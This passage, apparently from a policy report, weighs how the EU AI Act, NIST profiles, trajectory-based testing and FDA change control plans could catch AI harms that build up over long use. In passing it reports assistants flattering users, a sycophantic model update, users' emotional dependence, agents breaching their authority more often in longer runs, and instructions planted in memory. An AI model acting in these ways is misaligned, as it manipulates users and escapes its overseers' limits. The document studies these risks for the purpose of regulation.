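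How much providers monitor in practice will depend on guidance that doesn't exist yet. The original Act called for a binding template for monitoring plans by February 2026. The July 2026 amendment replaced it with Commission guidance, including a template, due by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties begin to apply to the uses in Annex III. Anyone who wants monitoring plans to cover slow harms could ask for the template to include a field headed "effects by length of use", which would require no change to the Act.

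### Does a system with memory "continue to learn"?

Article 15(4) explicitly addresses feedback loops. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, developers of high-risk systems that "continue to learn" after release must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk of biased outputs influencing later inputs, and must mitigate any loops that remain. The Act doesn't define "continue to learn", so it is uncertain whether the clause covers an assistant that stores notes about its user while its weights stay frozen.

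*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) reads the clause as applying specifically to online learning, in which a model continuously updates its parameters from new data. This is the usual technical sense of the words, and it matches the problem researchers know best, where a model retrains on data skewed by its own earlier decisions. On this reading, the clause does not cover persistent memory.

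There is a reasonable case for a wider reading that includes memory. The Act regulates systems, and a store of notes is part of a system, just as the model is. A recital describes "adaptiveness" as self-learning that lets a system change while in use. Article 43(4), which uses the same phrase about continuing to learn, refers to changes in the system and its performance, not in its parameters. Memory also fits the Act's description of a feedback loop almost exactly. For example, an assistant might write a slightly slanted summary of Tuesday's conversation, which the software feeds back to the model as an input on Wednesday.

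The wider reading has no clear limit. A document tool that remembers a customer's preferred spelling has changed while in use, but few people would say that it continues to learn. A court could limit the reading to stored material that affects the substance of later answers, but it would have to create that limit itself.

Defenders don't need to win this argument, because other parts of Article 15 apply whether or not a system learns. Article 15(1) requires high-risk systems to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle, and Nolte and colleagues conclude that this may require providers to address feedback loops even in a model that never updates. They give the example of a film recommender whose suggestions change users' tastes, which in turn change what it suggests next. The first sentence of Article 15(4) also requires resilience to errors and inconsistencies arising from a system's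 "interaction with natural persons". A false belief that a user types and the assistant repeats months later could count as such an error. If an outsider plants a malicious instruction in the assistant's memory, the cybersecurity duty in Article 15(5) applies.

Nobody has settled what "consistent" performance means, which weakens these other routes. Nolte and colleagues point out that machine learning researchers often measure it by variance, the spread of a metric such as accuracy around its average over some period. Variance doesn't depend on the order of the measurements. Suppose one tool's accuracy falls by half a point a month, from 95% to 89% over a year, while another's alternates every month between 90% and 94%. The standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is about 1.9 points for the first tool and 2.0 for the second, so the tool in steady decline counts as slightly more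 consistent. A standard could also require a test for trend, and Nolte and colleagues call for standards and guidelines on how providers should measure consistency. Technical guidance could fill this gap too, without any amendment to the Act.

### Products outside the high-risk tier

All of these duties apply only to high-risk systems, and most of the products that people talk to every day may never be classified as high-risk. Annex III does not cover a companion chatbot sold purely for friendship, so the chatbot's provider has no duties under Articles 9, 15 and 72, however long people use it. Even a general assistant that the Commission's draft guidelines would count as high-risk can lose that classification if its provider consistently excludes the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment.

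If a general assistant did stay in the high-risk tier, Article 9 might cover a surprisingly wide range of conversations. The article concerns the risks of using a system for its intended purpose, which for a general assistant includes talking about migraines and sisters. The risk management process would then rightly cover the office manager's conversations, but only because other customers might use the assistant for recruiting.

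Defenders can point to the Act's bans, which apply to every tier. Providers may not market systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, or that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation, where these materially distort behaviour in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A recital on these bans includes "harms that may be accumulated over time". Recitals aren't strictly binding, but Nolte and colleagues note that the EU's Court of Justice has given them great weight. The legislators therefore did have slow harm in mind, but they attached it to a prohibition with demanding conditions, which an assistant that agrees with a user a little too often is unlikely to meet.

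The Commission can also extend the high-risk list by itself, but only by adding uses within the areas that Annex III already covers, such as education and employment. Friendship isn't one of those areas. Parliament and the Council would have to amend the Act to add it, so defenders of the existing framework who propose this are asking for new law.

The rules for general-purpose AI models offer another route, because they apply to the model behind a chatbot whatever the chatbot is for. According to CSET's summary, Article 55 requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, secure the models, and track and report serious incidents. Under the safety chapter of the European Commission's Code of Practice, signatories update their report on a model when they have reason to think their case for accepting its risks no longer holds. Reasons can include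 a material change in how people use the model or in the products that contain it. For their most capable models, signatories normally send an update at least every six months. The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these providers on 2 August 2026, following the timetable in the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

Six-monthly updates would be frequent enough to catch many slow harms, but they cover only systemic risks, and loneliness or over-reliance will often not qualify. Incident reports may cover more of these harms. The Future of Life Institute (2025) explains that signatories look for incidents in media reports, research papers and incident databases, and give users and other companies a clear channel to report them. A first report is due within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, with updates every four weeks and a final report within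 60 days of resolution. The Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*, 2025).

Deadlines like these suit a sudden event. If a user's depression deepens over eight months of conversation, it is hard to say which day the incident occurred, and no single message may look alarming. The Code does require a report to include a timeline, the chain of events and a root cause, which a provider could also supply for a harm that developed over months. According to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, published by the law firm act legal, the Commission also wants providers to keep track of relevant information before any serious incident occurs. But a provider will report a slow harm only after someone has recognised the outcome as an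 incident and connected it to the conversations.

### Profiles for general-purpose models and agents

Defenders of the existing frameworks propose to remedy vague clauses with profiles, and several groups have written or begun them. Eight researchers, most of them at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote the most detailed one for general-purpose models. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) adapts NIST's subcategories and ISO/IEC 23894 for companies that develop the largest models.

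Some of their high-priority steps would help with changing risk. Developers should track important risks even if they can't yet measure them, so that they don't treat an unmeasured risk as a small one. They should repeat the main steps of the assessment at each major decision on development or deployment, and release models in stages. Each company should also take on the tasks for which it has much better information or more capability than others in the supply chain. For example, when a start-up builds a companion app on a licensed model, the start-up holds the conversation histories and the developer knows how it trained the model, so both need to take part in the assessment.

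None of those high-priority steps mentions persistent memory or length of use. Barrett and colleagues also left agents to a future version, although agents are the systems most likely to carry notes from one task to the next. Between the first and second editions, they shifted their focus further towards models and away from the products built on them. This makes sense for model developers, but much of what builds up through repeated interaction does so in the product.

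Work on agents has started elsewhere, mostly on security. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, has drafted an agentic profile of the NIST framework. In early 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which the law firm Pillsbury (2026) describes as supporting interoperable and secure agents. The initiative included a request for information on securing agents and a concept paper on identity. NIST has also proposed control overlays, which adapt controls from its general security catalogue to particular uses of AI, including single agents and groups of agents. KPMG (2026) reports on a preliminary draft of a Cyber AI Profile, which would extend NIST's Cybersecurity Framework to AI and complement the AI Risk Management Framework.

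This kind of security guidance is relevant to memory because attackers can plant instructions in an agent's notes. Controls over who may write to the notes, and logs of what changed, would also help an investigator reconstruct how a harm developed slowly. But they wouldn't flag a note that the user wrote in good faith, such as the office manager's remark that she prefers to manage her health without doctors. A profile would cover such notes only if it treated accurate, authorised memories as a possible source of risk.

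KPMG suggests that regulators may come to treat the Cyber AI Profile as a benchmark of diligence even though it is voluntary. This is plausible, and companies would then have a strong reason to follow it, because a regulator or court could ask why they had ignored well-known guidance. The same could happen with a profile on harms that develop slowly, if one existed.

One survey of experts offers partial evidence against the view that existing frameworks are enough. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) reports how more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and elsewhere ranked possible projects. A risk management framework for agentic AI, with continuous monitoring over the system's life, came tenth for importance and fourth for cost-effectiveness. It would be odd for experts to want another framework if the existing ones were enough. However, the ranking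 doesn't show that they wanted a new design, since a profile of the NIST framework could fit that description. The participants were also considering attacks and rogue agents, not lonely users. Gekker and colleagues disclose that some of them work for companies that sell AI security assessments or agent monitoring and could profit from the recommendations. RAND had independent reviewers check for that influence.

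Profile writers are working from a framework that is about to change. NIST plans to update the Playbook only after it finishes revising the framework. The deletions that the White House ordered don't concern time or memory, but NIST could easily use the revision to add length of use to Measure 2.4 or to the Playbook's list of groupings. The revision will be a fair test of the claim that existing frameworks can cover this problem.

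### The office manager's assistant under full application

If the provider of the office manager's assistant applied NIST's framework as its defenders want, it could take the following steps without adding a clause to the framework.

| NIST subcategory | What the provider does |
|---|---|
| Measure 2.4 (monitoring in production) | Compares how often the assistant endorses doubtful claims for new accounts and for accounts with six and twelve months of memory |
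| Measure 3.2 (risks that resist measurement) | Makes one person responsible for the risk of withdrawal from friends and doctors, and interviews a sample of long-term users twice a year |
| Measure 3.3 (feedback from users) | Lets users report a pattern, such as "it always takes my side", as well as a single bad answer |
| Manage 2.4 (disengaging a system) | Sets a limit in advance, and switches off memory for health and relationships if twelve-month accounts exceed it |
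| Manage 4.1 (change management) | Tests each new model with year-old memories as well as an empty one |

The last row would matter in her case because both of the year's replacement models inherited the notes about her colleague and her sister. A tester could have loaded realistic old notes and seen how each model handled them before she used it. Such tests cost little compared with training a model, and they could use invented notes, so nobody would have to read hers.

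The interviews and the comparison by account age are weaker tools. They might show that long-term users see their doctors less, but that may be because people who prefer to avoid doctors are more likely to keep talking to an assistant. And a provider that found a small average effect could reasonably decide it was within its risk tolerance, which NIST leaves providers to set.

The provider mostly decides whether to do any of this, unless its assistant falls in the EU's high-risk tier. Even a provider that did everything in the table would be comparing groups of accounts at intervals. It would learn that twelve-month accounts differ from new ones, but not how one user's bad day in March was recorded in a note, how that note shaped the advice she got in June, or how that advice led her to stop phoning her sister.

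## The view that assessment should judge whole histories of use

Comparing year-old accounts with new ones can show that long use is associated with worse answers, but it leaves out the order of events. Li and colleagues argue that this order is often part of the risk. They want assessors to judge trajectories, and they object to reasoning that makes trajectories easy to ignore.

### Trajectory neglect

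On this view, an assessor has to do more than count small failures, because earlier exchanges can change the effect of later ones. An answer can seem more credible each time a system repeats it, and a request for personal information can be more persuasive once the user trusts the system. Suppose an assistant gives someone nine replies that take her side in a quarrel and one that asks how the other person might see it. She may call that person if the question comes first, but dismiss it if it comes tenth. An assessor who only counted agreeable replies would give both histories the same score.

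Li and colleagues use the term "trajectory neglect" for the underestimation of such harms when safety work concentrates on vivid catastrophes, isolated outputs and identifiable incidents. They give three reasons why slow harms are hard to see:

- **Salience.** Anyone can copy and inspect a dangerous answer, but a gradual loss of interest in other people's views leaves no such record.
- **Attribution.** People may withdraw from others because they use an assistant, turn to one because they were already isolated, or both.
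- **Measurement.** A test of outputs has a target behaviour and a scoring rule. A study of users needs an outcome, a period and a baseline, and its average can hide a harmed minority.

This argument shows only that being hard to see is a bad reason to give a risk low priority. It is not evidence that the harm exists, and it doesn't rank accumulative risks above catastrophic ones.

Li and colleagues reject the inference that a system is safe for sustained use because testers sampled its outputs and found none unacceptable. Test results about replies don't establish what happens over months of use. Longer test conversations don't solve this problem if testers label only the final answer. Their objection is sound, although they don't name a developer who explicitly reasons this way. A company can make this inference without stating it, as OpenAI did when it released its sycophantic update after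 good results in standard tests and a small trial.

Li and colleagues base their concern on social media, where every post in a feed can be acceptable while the feed as a whole stays narrow. In one study they cite, people who received positive feedback for expressing moral outrage expressed more of it later. In another, social media use was associated with better momentary well-being for some adolescents and worse for others. Li and colleagues suspect that a conversation can form a tighter feedback loop than a feed. An assistant can tailor a reply to the user's latest objection, infer her fears from what she says, remember them, and draw on them when she asks about something else. They present this as a hypothesis about design and give no evidence on which technology has the larger effect.

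### From civilisational collapse to a single user

The idea of accumulative AI risk comes from debates about human extinction. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive risks, which are abrupt events such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, from accumulative ones, which build up through smaller disruptions that weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares accumulative risk to climate change, where individually minor emissions add up. In her scenario for 2040, AI-driven manipulation, security failures, surveillance and job losses worsen one another as they spread through economic, political and military systems.

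Li and colleagues apply a similar argument on a much smaller scale, to harms that one person can suffer and that need no trigger or collapse. This makes their claim easier to test than Kasirzadeh's. Researchers can follow a few hundred users of an assistant for several months, but they can't run a trial on the fragility of civilisation, and Kasirzadeh leaves open where the critical thresholds lie. Evidence that the assistant made those users lonelier would only weakly support her hypothesis.

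In *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems*, Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2024) had already proposed changing the tests. Their "interaction harms" include manipulation, over-reliance and unhealthy attachment. They criticise ordinary evaluations for mostly testing single replies, treating all users as alike, and measuring what a model does instead of how it affects people. For example, labelling a reply as empathetic doesn't show whether it made someone dependent.

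They also distinguish two kinds of harmful behaviour that a single-reply test will miss. Compositional behaviour consists of replies that each look benign and become worrying only through repetition. Emergent behaviour appears after several turns, as when a chatbot begins to talk about its own feelings. Testers can catch emergent behaviour by checking each reply in longer conversations, but that won't work for compositional behaviour, because there may be no bad reply to find.

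### What an assessor would do differently

Under this view, assessors would write histories as well as prompts. Li and colleagues suggest varying repetition, the order in which a user discloses things, disagreement, pauses between sessions, changes of topic and memory settings. Even with only two values for each, there are 64 combinations, and simulating 100 conversations for each combination would produce 6,400 histories. Assessors could then check whether the system becomes more certain about an unresolved question, raises a vulnerability outside the context in which the user revealed it, or keeps leaving out relevant alternatives, and whether it changes course when the user corrects it.

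The provider would report the deployed product's memory defaults, system instructions, objectives and access to information, and state which contexts remain untested.

Assessors would also measure three things separately: system behaviour, such as repeatedly endorsing a doubtful belief; patterns of use, such as a growing habit of asking for advice; and user outcomes, such as lower satisfaction with friends. Evidence of one doesn't establish the others. Simulated users can help measure system behaviour, but they can't become lonely, so claims about outcomes need evidence from people. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest validated questionnaires, such as one that measures regret over a decision, along with records of whether people later follow the system's suggestions.

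Each source of evidence has weaknesses. Chat logs are realistic and plentiful, but companies hold most of them, and they rarely show what caused an outcome. Controlled studies are better at isolating causes but are expensive and somewhat artificial. Simulations let researchers explore situations that would be unethical to try on real people, but they can misrepresent marginalised groups.

How much evidence a provider needs would depend on the role it claims for its product. A tool for an isolated task would need much less than a persistent personal adviser. Providers of products meant for companionship or recurring advice would describe their evidence on sustained use, including whom they studied and for how long.

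This rule could let a provider reduce its obligations by advertising modestly, even though people often use a general assistant as an adviser however it is marketed. Li and colleagues partly address this by also tying the evidence to the plausible mechanism of harm. Persistent memory is such a mechanism however the product is described. Taking into account how people actually use the assistant would be a further safeguard.

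### A taxonomy of relational risks

The risk categories in most frameworks are too broad for this kind of assessment. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes finer ones for companion chatbots. Its Taxonomy of Relational Risks lists 14 behaviours related to emotional overreliance separately from 35 harms to individuals, their relationships or their wider social lives. It defines emotional overreliance as reliance that becomes increasingly intense, compulsive, exclusive or damaging to autonomy. The taxonomy draws the behaviours from 44 papers and the harms from 69, and defines both by signs that a reader could find in a transcript.

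They then applied the taxonomy to 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of the companion apps Character.AI and Replika, leaving out pure role-play. Three to five people coded each transcript independently, and they kept a label only if a majority agreed on it. Median agreement was 0.76 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, across the 36 labels for which they could calculate it. Overreliance behaviours appeared in 63.2% of the conversations but in only 9.8% of users' messages, and five conversations contained 61% of those messages. The coders found harm in 12 conversations, or 10.5%.

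The table shows the categories most relevant to harm that builds up. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision (the share of a detector's flags that are correct) with recall (the share of real cases it finds).

| Category | What the user does | Instances found | Best detector's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence | Turns to the chatbot itself for comfort | 178 | 0.78 |
| Deference | Lets it settle emotionally important judgments | 87 | 0.93 |
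| Exclusivity | Treats it as the only one who can meet a need | 16 | 0.96 |
| Social substitution | Sees no need to talk to other people | 5 | 0 |
| Distress (three behaviours) | Is upset by conflict, perceived indifference or a reply that breaks the chatbot's role | 93 | 0.77 to 0.96 |

The 63.2% figure needs careful reading. Sharing private details and treating the chatbot as a real companion account for 62% of recorded instances, and Nguyen and colleagues say that neither is harmful in itself. More than half of the recorded harms are negative emotions (anger, distress or sadness), and a single reply can cause some of these. For example, when one man told Replika that his wife was cheating on him, it asked for his name. Nguyen and colleagues also count "dependency" as a harm and "emotional dependence" as a behaviour, so some of the overlap between harms and behaviours may come from the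 definitions.

The histories were also short. Among the 63 donors whose files had usable timestamps, the median history covered 0.1 days (about two and a half hours), although a few very long ones raised the average to 92 days. The data therefore provide a good list of warning signs but little evidence of how those signs develop. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't consistently trace escalation or show that the behaviours cause harm.

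### How well the detector works

For each behaviour, the researchers gave an open language model one message from a user, with up to five turns on either side, and asked whether the behaviour was present. They tried three models and several ways of prompting, some with seven worked examples from other users. Twelve of the 14 behaviours reached the target, an F1 of at least 0.70 together with a second measure of balance, in at least one set-up. These scores are probably slightly too high, because the researchers chose the best set-up for each behaviour using the same data they used to score it.

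A bigger problem is that the test sets contained one positive case for every four negatives, and real conversations contain far fewer positives. A detector with 80% precision and 80% recall on such a set, close to the result for dependence, wrongly flags 5% of the negatives. In the donated conversations, about 1.4% of users' messages showed dependence, so 10,000 messages would contain about 140 real cases. The detector would find 112 of them and raise 493 false alarms, so fewer than one flag in five would be correct. Half of the test negatives were deliberately difficult, so the real false-alarm rate could be lower. But precision would fall further on a general assistant, where signs of dependence are likely to be rarer.

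Social substitution and compulsive return to the chatbot were the only behaviours that no detector found. Coders had found only six instances of the two combined, so the failure may reflect scarce data. But they are also among the behaviours that depend most on a person's life over time. A detector that reads 11 turns can't detect that someone comes back every night. A provider would need another layer to count flags across months and judge whether they are becoming more frequent, and researchers haven't yet tested whether an increase predicts harm.

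### What OpenAI has adopted

OpenAI took up part of the proposal in October 2025, when it added emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for its future models. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* distinguishes healthy engagement from exclusive attachment at the expense of someone's relationships, well-being or obligations. The company estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, showed possible signs of heightened attachment. In a test on more than 1,000 difficult conversations, automated graders found that an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended 97% of the time, up from 50% for the previous version. The test measured the model's replies and did not track what happened to users afterwards.

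OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) introduced a more demanding test in March. A simulated user, meant to be realistic but adversarial, reacts to the model's replies, so the conversation can take different directions. Graders check every reply instead of only the last. The share of replies that were acceptable on emotional reliance rose from 94.5% for GPT-5.1 Instant to 95.2% for GPT-5.2 Instant and 99.2% for GPT-5.3 Instant. OpenAI kept these simulations for GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a further improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol and a separate emotional-reliance test for users under 18.

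These conversations can reveal emergent behaviour better than single prompts can. They reveal compositional behaviour much less well, because the score is the share of replies that comply with policy. A model that gently took the user's side 50 times could score 100% if no single reply broke a rule.

In other work, OpenAI comes closer to judging histories of use. A safeguard called "safety context" combines safety signals from several conversations, and OpenAI tests it on difficult cases involving self-harm and violence. In tests of its always-on agents, called dots, the company varied the number of tasks between the first and the last. Increasing that number from five to ten raised the rate of moderate breaches of the agent's authority from 8.6% to 19.7%.

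OpenAI also has links to the research behind this view. Lama Ahmad, who works there, co-wrote the paper by Ibrahim and colleagues. Munmun De Choudhury, who co-supervised the taxonomy, sits on the company's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI.

### Cost, delay and ordinary influence

Critics object that such studies are expensive and could delay useful products. A company that updates a model several times a day, as Cursor sometimes does, could not run a study lasting weeks on every version. Li and colleagues, who don't ask for certainty before release, reply that providers can match the evidence to the product's role and try reversible safeguards while stronger evidence develops.

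Ibrahim and colleagues offer a more practical answer. Once an experiment with people has linked a system behaviour to an effect on users, testers can use that behaviour as a proxy in a quick automated test. If a trial found that repeated endorsement makes people less willing to repair a quarrel, for example, the developer could count endorsements in each new version without repeating the trial. This answers much of the objection about delay, because the slow research supports a claim about how the behaviour affects users, and that claim can remain true when the system changes. The proxy would still need occasional checks with people, since training a model to lower the count might produce one that flatters users in ways the count misses.

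Another objection is that this view treats any influence on a user as a harm. Good teachers change their students' beliefs and habits over months, so an assessment that penalised all lasting change would count good teaching as harmful. But Li and colleagues accept that advice is often meant to change people. They argue that persuasion becomes manipulation when it exploits a vulnerability or conceals its purpose. An assessor can name an adverse outcome, weigh any benefits, and also ask whether users understood the purpose of a recommendation, considered alternatives and could decline it.

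That answer works in principle, but someone still has to decide which outcomes are adverse. Nguyen and colleagues concede that their labels may contain assumptions about how people should seek support, which matters most for people with few other sources of support. Even the clinicians who scored replies for OpenAI agreed only 71% to 77% of the time.

More intrusive responses should require stronger evidence. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that if a user keeps deferring to a chatbot, it could ask for her own judgment before offering a recommendation. A mistaken prompt would do her little harm, but they say automated detection alone shouldn't justify high-stakes intervention. Mild responses need testing too. Li and colleagues cite evidence from social media that exposure to opposing views can increase polarisation, so an assistant that contradicted its users more often might make some of them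 more stubborn. Tracking users' histories also means reading their private conversations, which is a serious objection.

### The office manager's year as one history

For the office manager's assistant, a tester could compress the year into 12 simulated sessions. In March, after a quarrel, the user types that her sister is unreliable. In April, she mentions that her sister drove her to hospital during a migraine. In June, she asks whether to invite her sister to stay. The tester would run this history once with memory on and once with it off, then repeat both runs with the March and April remarks swapped.

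Suppose the assistant advises against the visit in 30% of runs with memory and 10% of runs without it. If the tester has run enough histories to rule out chance, the difference must come from memory, because nothing else changed. Comparing old accounts with new ones can't show that memory is the cause, because the accounts belong to different people. If the order of the remarks also changes the advice, the assistant may be giving too much weight to the first or last remark.

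The provider could then make the assistant ask whether an old note is still true before relying on it, and rerun the same histories. It might also stop notes about family quarrels from affecting answers about work, or let the user decide where such notes apply. Limiting the length of conversations would not help, because each of her conversations was short and the note carried over from one to the next.

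The simulation can't show whether a real person would stop phoning her sister. To find out, the provider could recruit volunteers, randomly switch memory of health and relationships on or off for each one, and record their contact with family and doctors at the start and after six months. The relational-risk detectors would be of limited help, because the office manager may stop making the calls without ever writing that she has no need of other people.

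The provider replaces her model twice during the year. It can rerun the simulated histories on each new version within days, but it can't repeat a six-month study of volunteers each time. Somebody has to decide how much a model may change before the earlier evidence no longer applies.

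## The view that permitted changes should be fixed before release

Supporters of predetermined change want the provider to state before release which changes it may make to a system, how it will test each one, and which results would rule it out. An assessor approves this plan along with the system, and changes within the plan then need no new approval.

Fixing the permitted changes before release allows a system to improve without letting it change unchecked. The approach comes mainly from medicine, where a hospital might otherwise have to keep using a tumour detector after its manufacturer had trained a better one.

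### The FDA's change control plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally evaluates a medical device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. Significant changes generally need a new submission. That works for a hip implant but burdens manufacturers that regularly retrain their software on new scans. In 2019 the agency therefore proposed the "predetermined change control plan". *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Covington, dates the first plans to 2020, before Congress gave them an explicit legal basis.

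Congress took this approach to medical devices in December 2022, when it added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A manufacturer needs no new submission for a change that is consistent with a plan the FDA has approved or cleared, as long as the device keeps its intended use. If the manufacturer departs from the plan, the device is generally "adulterated and misbranded" under the law, and the FDA can seize it or seek an injunction.

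The FDA's non-binding guidance *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) says a plan should have three parts. The current version of the guidance dates from August 2025.

The first is the description of modifications. The FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes, each of which the manufacturer can test. The manufacturer also states how often it expects to update the device, whether updates will be automatic, and whether every device will get the same update. The FDA suggests setting boundaries on automatic updates.

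The modification protocol covers how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It sets the pass mark in advance and keeps test data separate from training data. The tests compare each new version with both the original device and the version it replaces. If a new version fails for a reason related to the plan, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't release the change.

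In the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change, considers how one change affects another, and describes the cumulative effect of making them all.

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is an intensive-care monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The plan lets the manufacturer retrain the monitor's model to reduce false alarms, as long as it still detects instability about as well as the original. After retraining, the model can unexpectedly also predict instability before it begins. Although this could save lives, the manufacturer needs a new submission before advertising the new ability, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions.

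Few manufacturers use these plans. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues found them for only 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. The researchers call this a possible missed opportunity and say that the barriers have not yet been identified. Some manufacturers may not expect to change their models much, in which case the low figure would be weak evidence against the plans.

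### Substantial modification in the EU

The EU AI Act contains a much shorter version of the same idea. Under Article 43(4) (European Commission, *Article 43*), a high-risk system that has passed its conformity assessment (the check that it meets the Act's requirements) needs a new one after a "substantial modification". A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. The European Commission's *Recital 128* gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance.

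Article 43(4) exempts changes to systems that "continue to learn" if the provider determined those changes at the first assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation. As in Article 15, it is unclear whether a system with memory continues to learn. The answer may not matter much for an assistant. If the provider designed the assistant to store notes and documented this, a year of notes is probably not an unplanned change either way.

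The EU and US approaches differ more in who checks the plan. The FDA reviews it before the device goes on sale. Under the AI Act, providers of most Annex III systems assess their own conformity, so the maker of a recruitment tool could write a generous plan and approve it itself. Article 43(4) also doesn't specify which earlier version a provider should test against. According to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report by the think tank CERRE, the Commission's AI Office is preparing guidelines on substantial modification. Those guidelines could fill the gap. The July 2026 amendment changed Article 43, but the Commission's page still shows the earlier text.

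### A classifier that may retrain every quarter

Suppose the FDA has approved software that looks for tumours on chest scans. The plan lets the manufacturer retrain it every quarter if its sensitivity, the share of real tumours it finds, is at least 88% in each of three age groups. The figures below are invented, and each group has the same number of tumours.

| Version | Under 50 | 50–69 | 70 and over | Average | Decision |
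|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92% | 94% | 93% | 93.0% | Approved by the FDA |
| First update | 91.5% | 95% | 94% | 93.5% | Permitted |
| A rival candidate for the first update | 87% | 97% | 98% | 94.0% | Refused |
| Eighth update | 88% | 96% | 95% | 93.0% | Permitted |

The refused version has the best average in the table, but it falls below the floor for patients under 50. A plan based only on the average would have permitted it.

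Small permitted changes can add up. Each quarterly update lowers sensitivity for younger patients by half a percentage point, but sensitivity never drops below 88%, so the manufacturer may release every update. After eight updates over two years, the software misses 12 of every 100 tumours in this group instead of 8, an increase of 50%, although average sensitivity is the same as when the FDA approved the original.

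The floor at least limits the total decline. If the plan only required each version to be within one point of the previous one, sensitivity could fall by half a point every quarter for as long as the manufacturer kept updating. A better rule would prohibit sensitivity in any age group from falling more than two points below the original, which would stop the fifth update, at 89.5%. The FDA's advice to test against the original as well as the previous version makes such a rule possible, and its intensive-care example uses one.

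Small declines are also hard to measure. If the test set contains 200 tumours from younger patients, a version whose true detection rate in that group is only 87% has nearly a 40% chance of scoring 88% or more. If a manufacturer tried four such versions, each on a fresh test set, there would be roughly an 85% chance that at least one would pass. The plan could require a score high enough to rule out luck at the usual 95% level, but then a version exactly as good as the original would fail about a third of the time. A larger test set would reduce both errors, but collecting one is expensive if tumours are rare in that age group.

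A plan also limits only what it measures. A rule about sensitivity would allow false alarms to rise from 6% to 14% over the same two years, because even software that flagged every scan would find every tumour. For every 10,000 healthy patients, that rise would mean 1,400 needless follow-ups instead of 600. The FDA recommends checking specifications that a change might affect indirectly, so a careful reviewer would probably insist on a limit for false alarms. A loss of skill among radiologists who rely on the software is much harder to cover, because the plan doesn't require a test when only the people change.

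### Devices that change differently for each user

The FDA's guidance allows some devices to adapt to a particular hospital or patient. In one example, software that recommends ventilator settings retrains on data from patients with a particular condition, and the manufacturer updates it only at the sites concerned. But the manufacturer must state in advance which local conditions justify a change, and each planned change needs its own test.

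A language model with memory fits this approach badly, because the provider can't list in advance what users will tell it. Even a memory of only 40 yes-or-no facts about each person could take $2^{40}$ forms, about 1.1 trillion.

The problem came up on 6 November 2025, when an FDA advisory committee discussed generative AI devices for mental health. According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), the agency asked about a hypothetical prescription chatbot for adults with major depression who are not in therapy. Members thought it could improve access and reduce waiting times, but worried that it might miss signs of harm, that its performance might drift and that patients might come to depend on it. They wanted the manufacturer to track drift, engagement patterns and possible overuse after release. A manufacturer can describe a planned model update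 in a change control plan, but it could not describe overuse there, because overuse is not a modification.

An FDA official presented change control plans at the meeting as a way to manage future updates. Asked about revalidation, Diana Zuckerman, who heads the non-profit National Center for Health Research, said constantly changing systems are nearly impossible to evaluate, especially with the FDA's limited resources. Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen wanted the agency to examine drift before approval rather than later. Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth, whose team's chatbot Therabot had reduced symptoms of depression and anxiety in a randomised trial, thought developers should evaluate their systems continually while the FDA audits how they do it.

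Abrams's demand is more practical for memory than for model updates, because a manufacturer can simulate a year of patients' notes before approval but can't test a model that doesn't exist yet. Jacobson's proposal would cover future models, but patients would have to trust the developer to report bad results about its own product.

The FDA returned to the subject in August 2026 with *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that is not guidance and proposes no change of policy. According to Arnold & Porter's summary, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a device may change because the manufacturer updates it, because the model itself evolves, or because another company updates the underlying model. Risk can also rise without any update, when a conversation that begins with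 general information becomes more directive. The FDA names change control plans as one option, and asks whether it could accept more uncertainty at approval in return for stronger monitoring afterwards.

*How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that patients, providers and companies had filed hundreds of comments by early November. The FDA has little experience of approving generative AI devices. A government spokesperson told the trade publication MedTech Dive, for an article on the August paper, that the agency had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none with generative AI. A pilot programme lets some companies collect real-world data without premarket authorisation. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy over the phone through an AI voice agent.

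### Limits on outcomes instead of mechanisms

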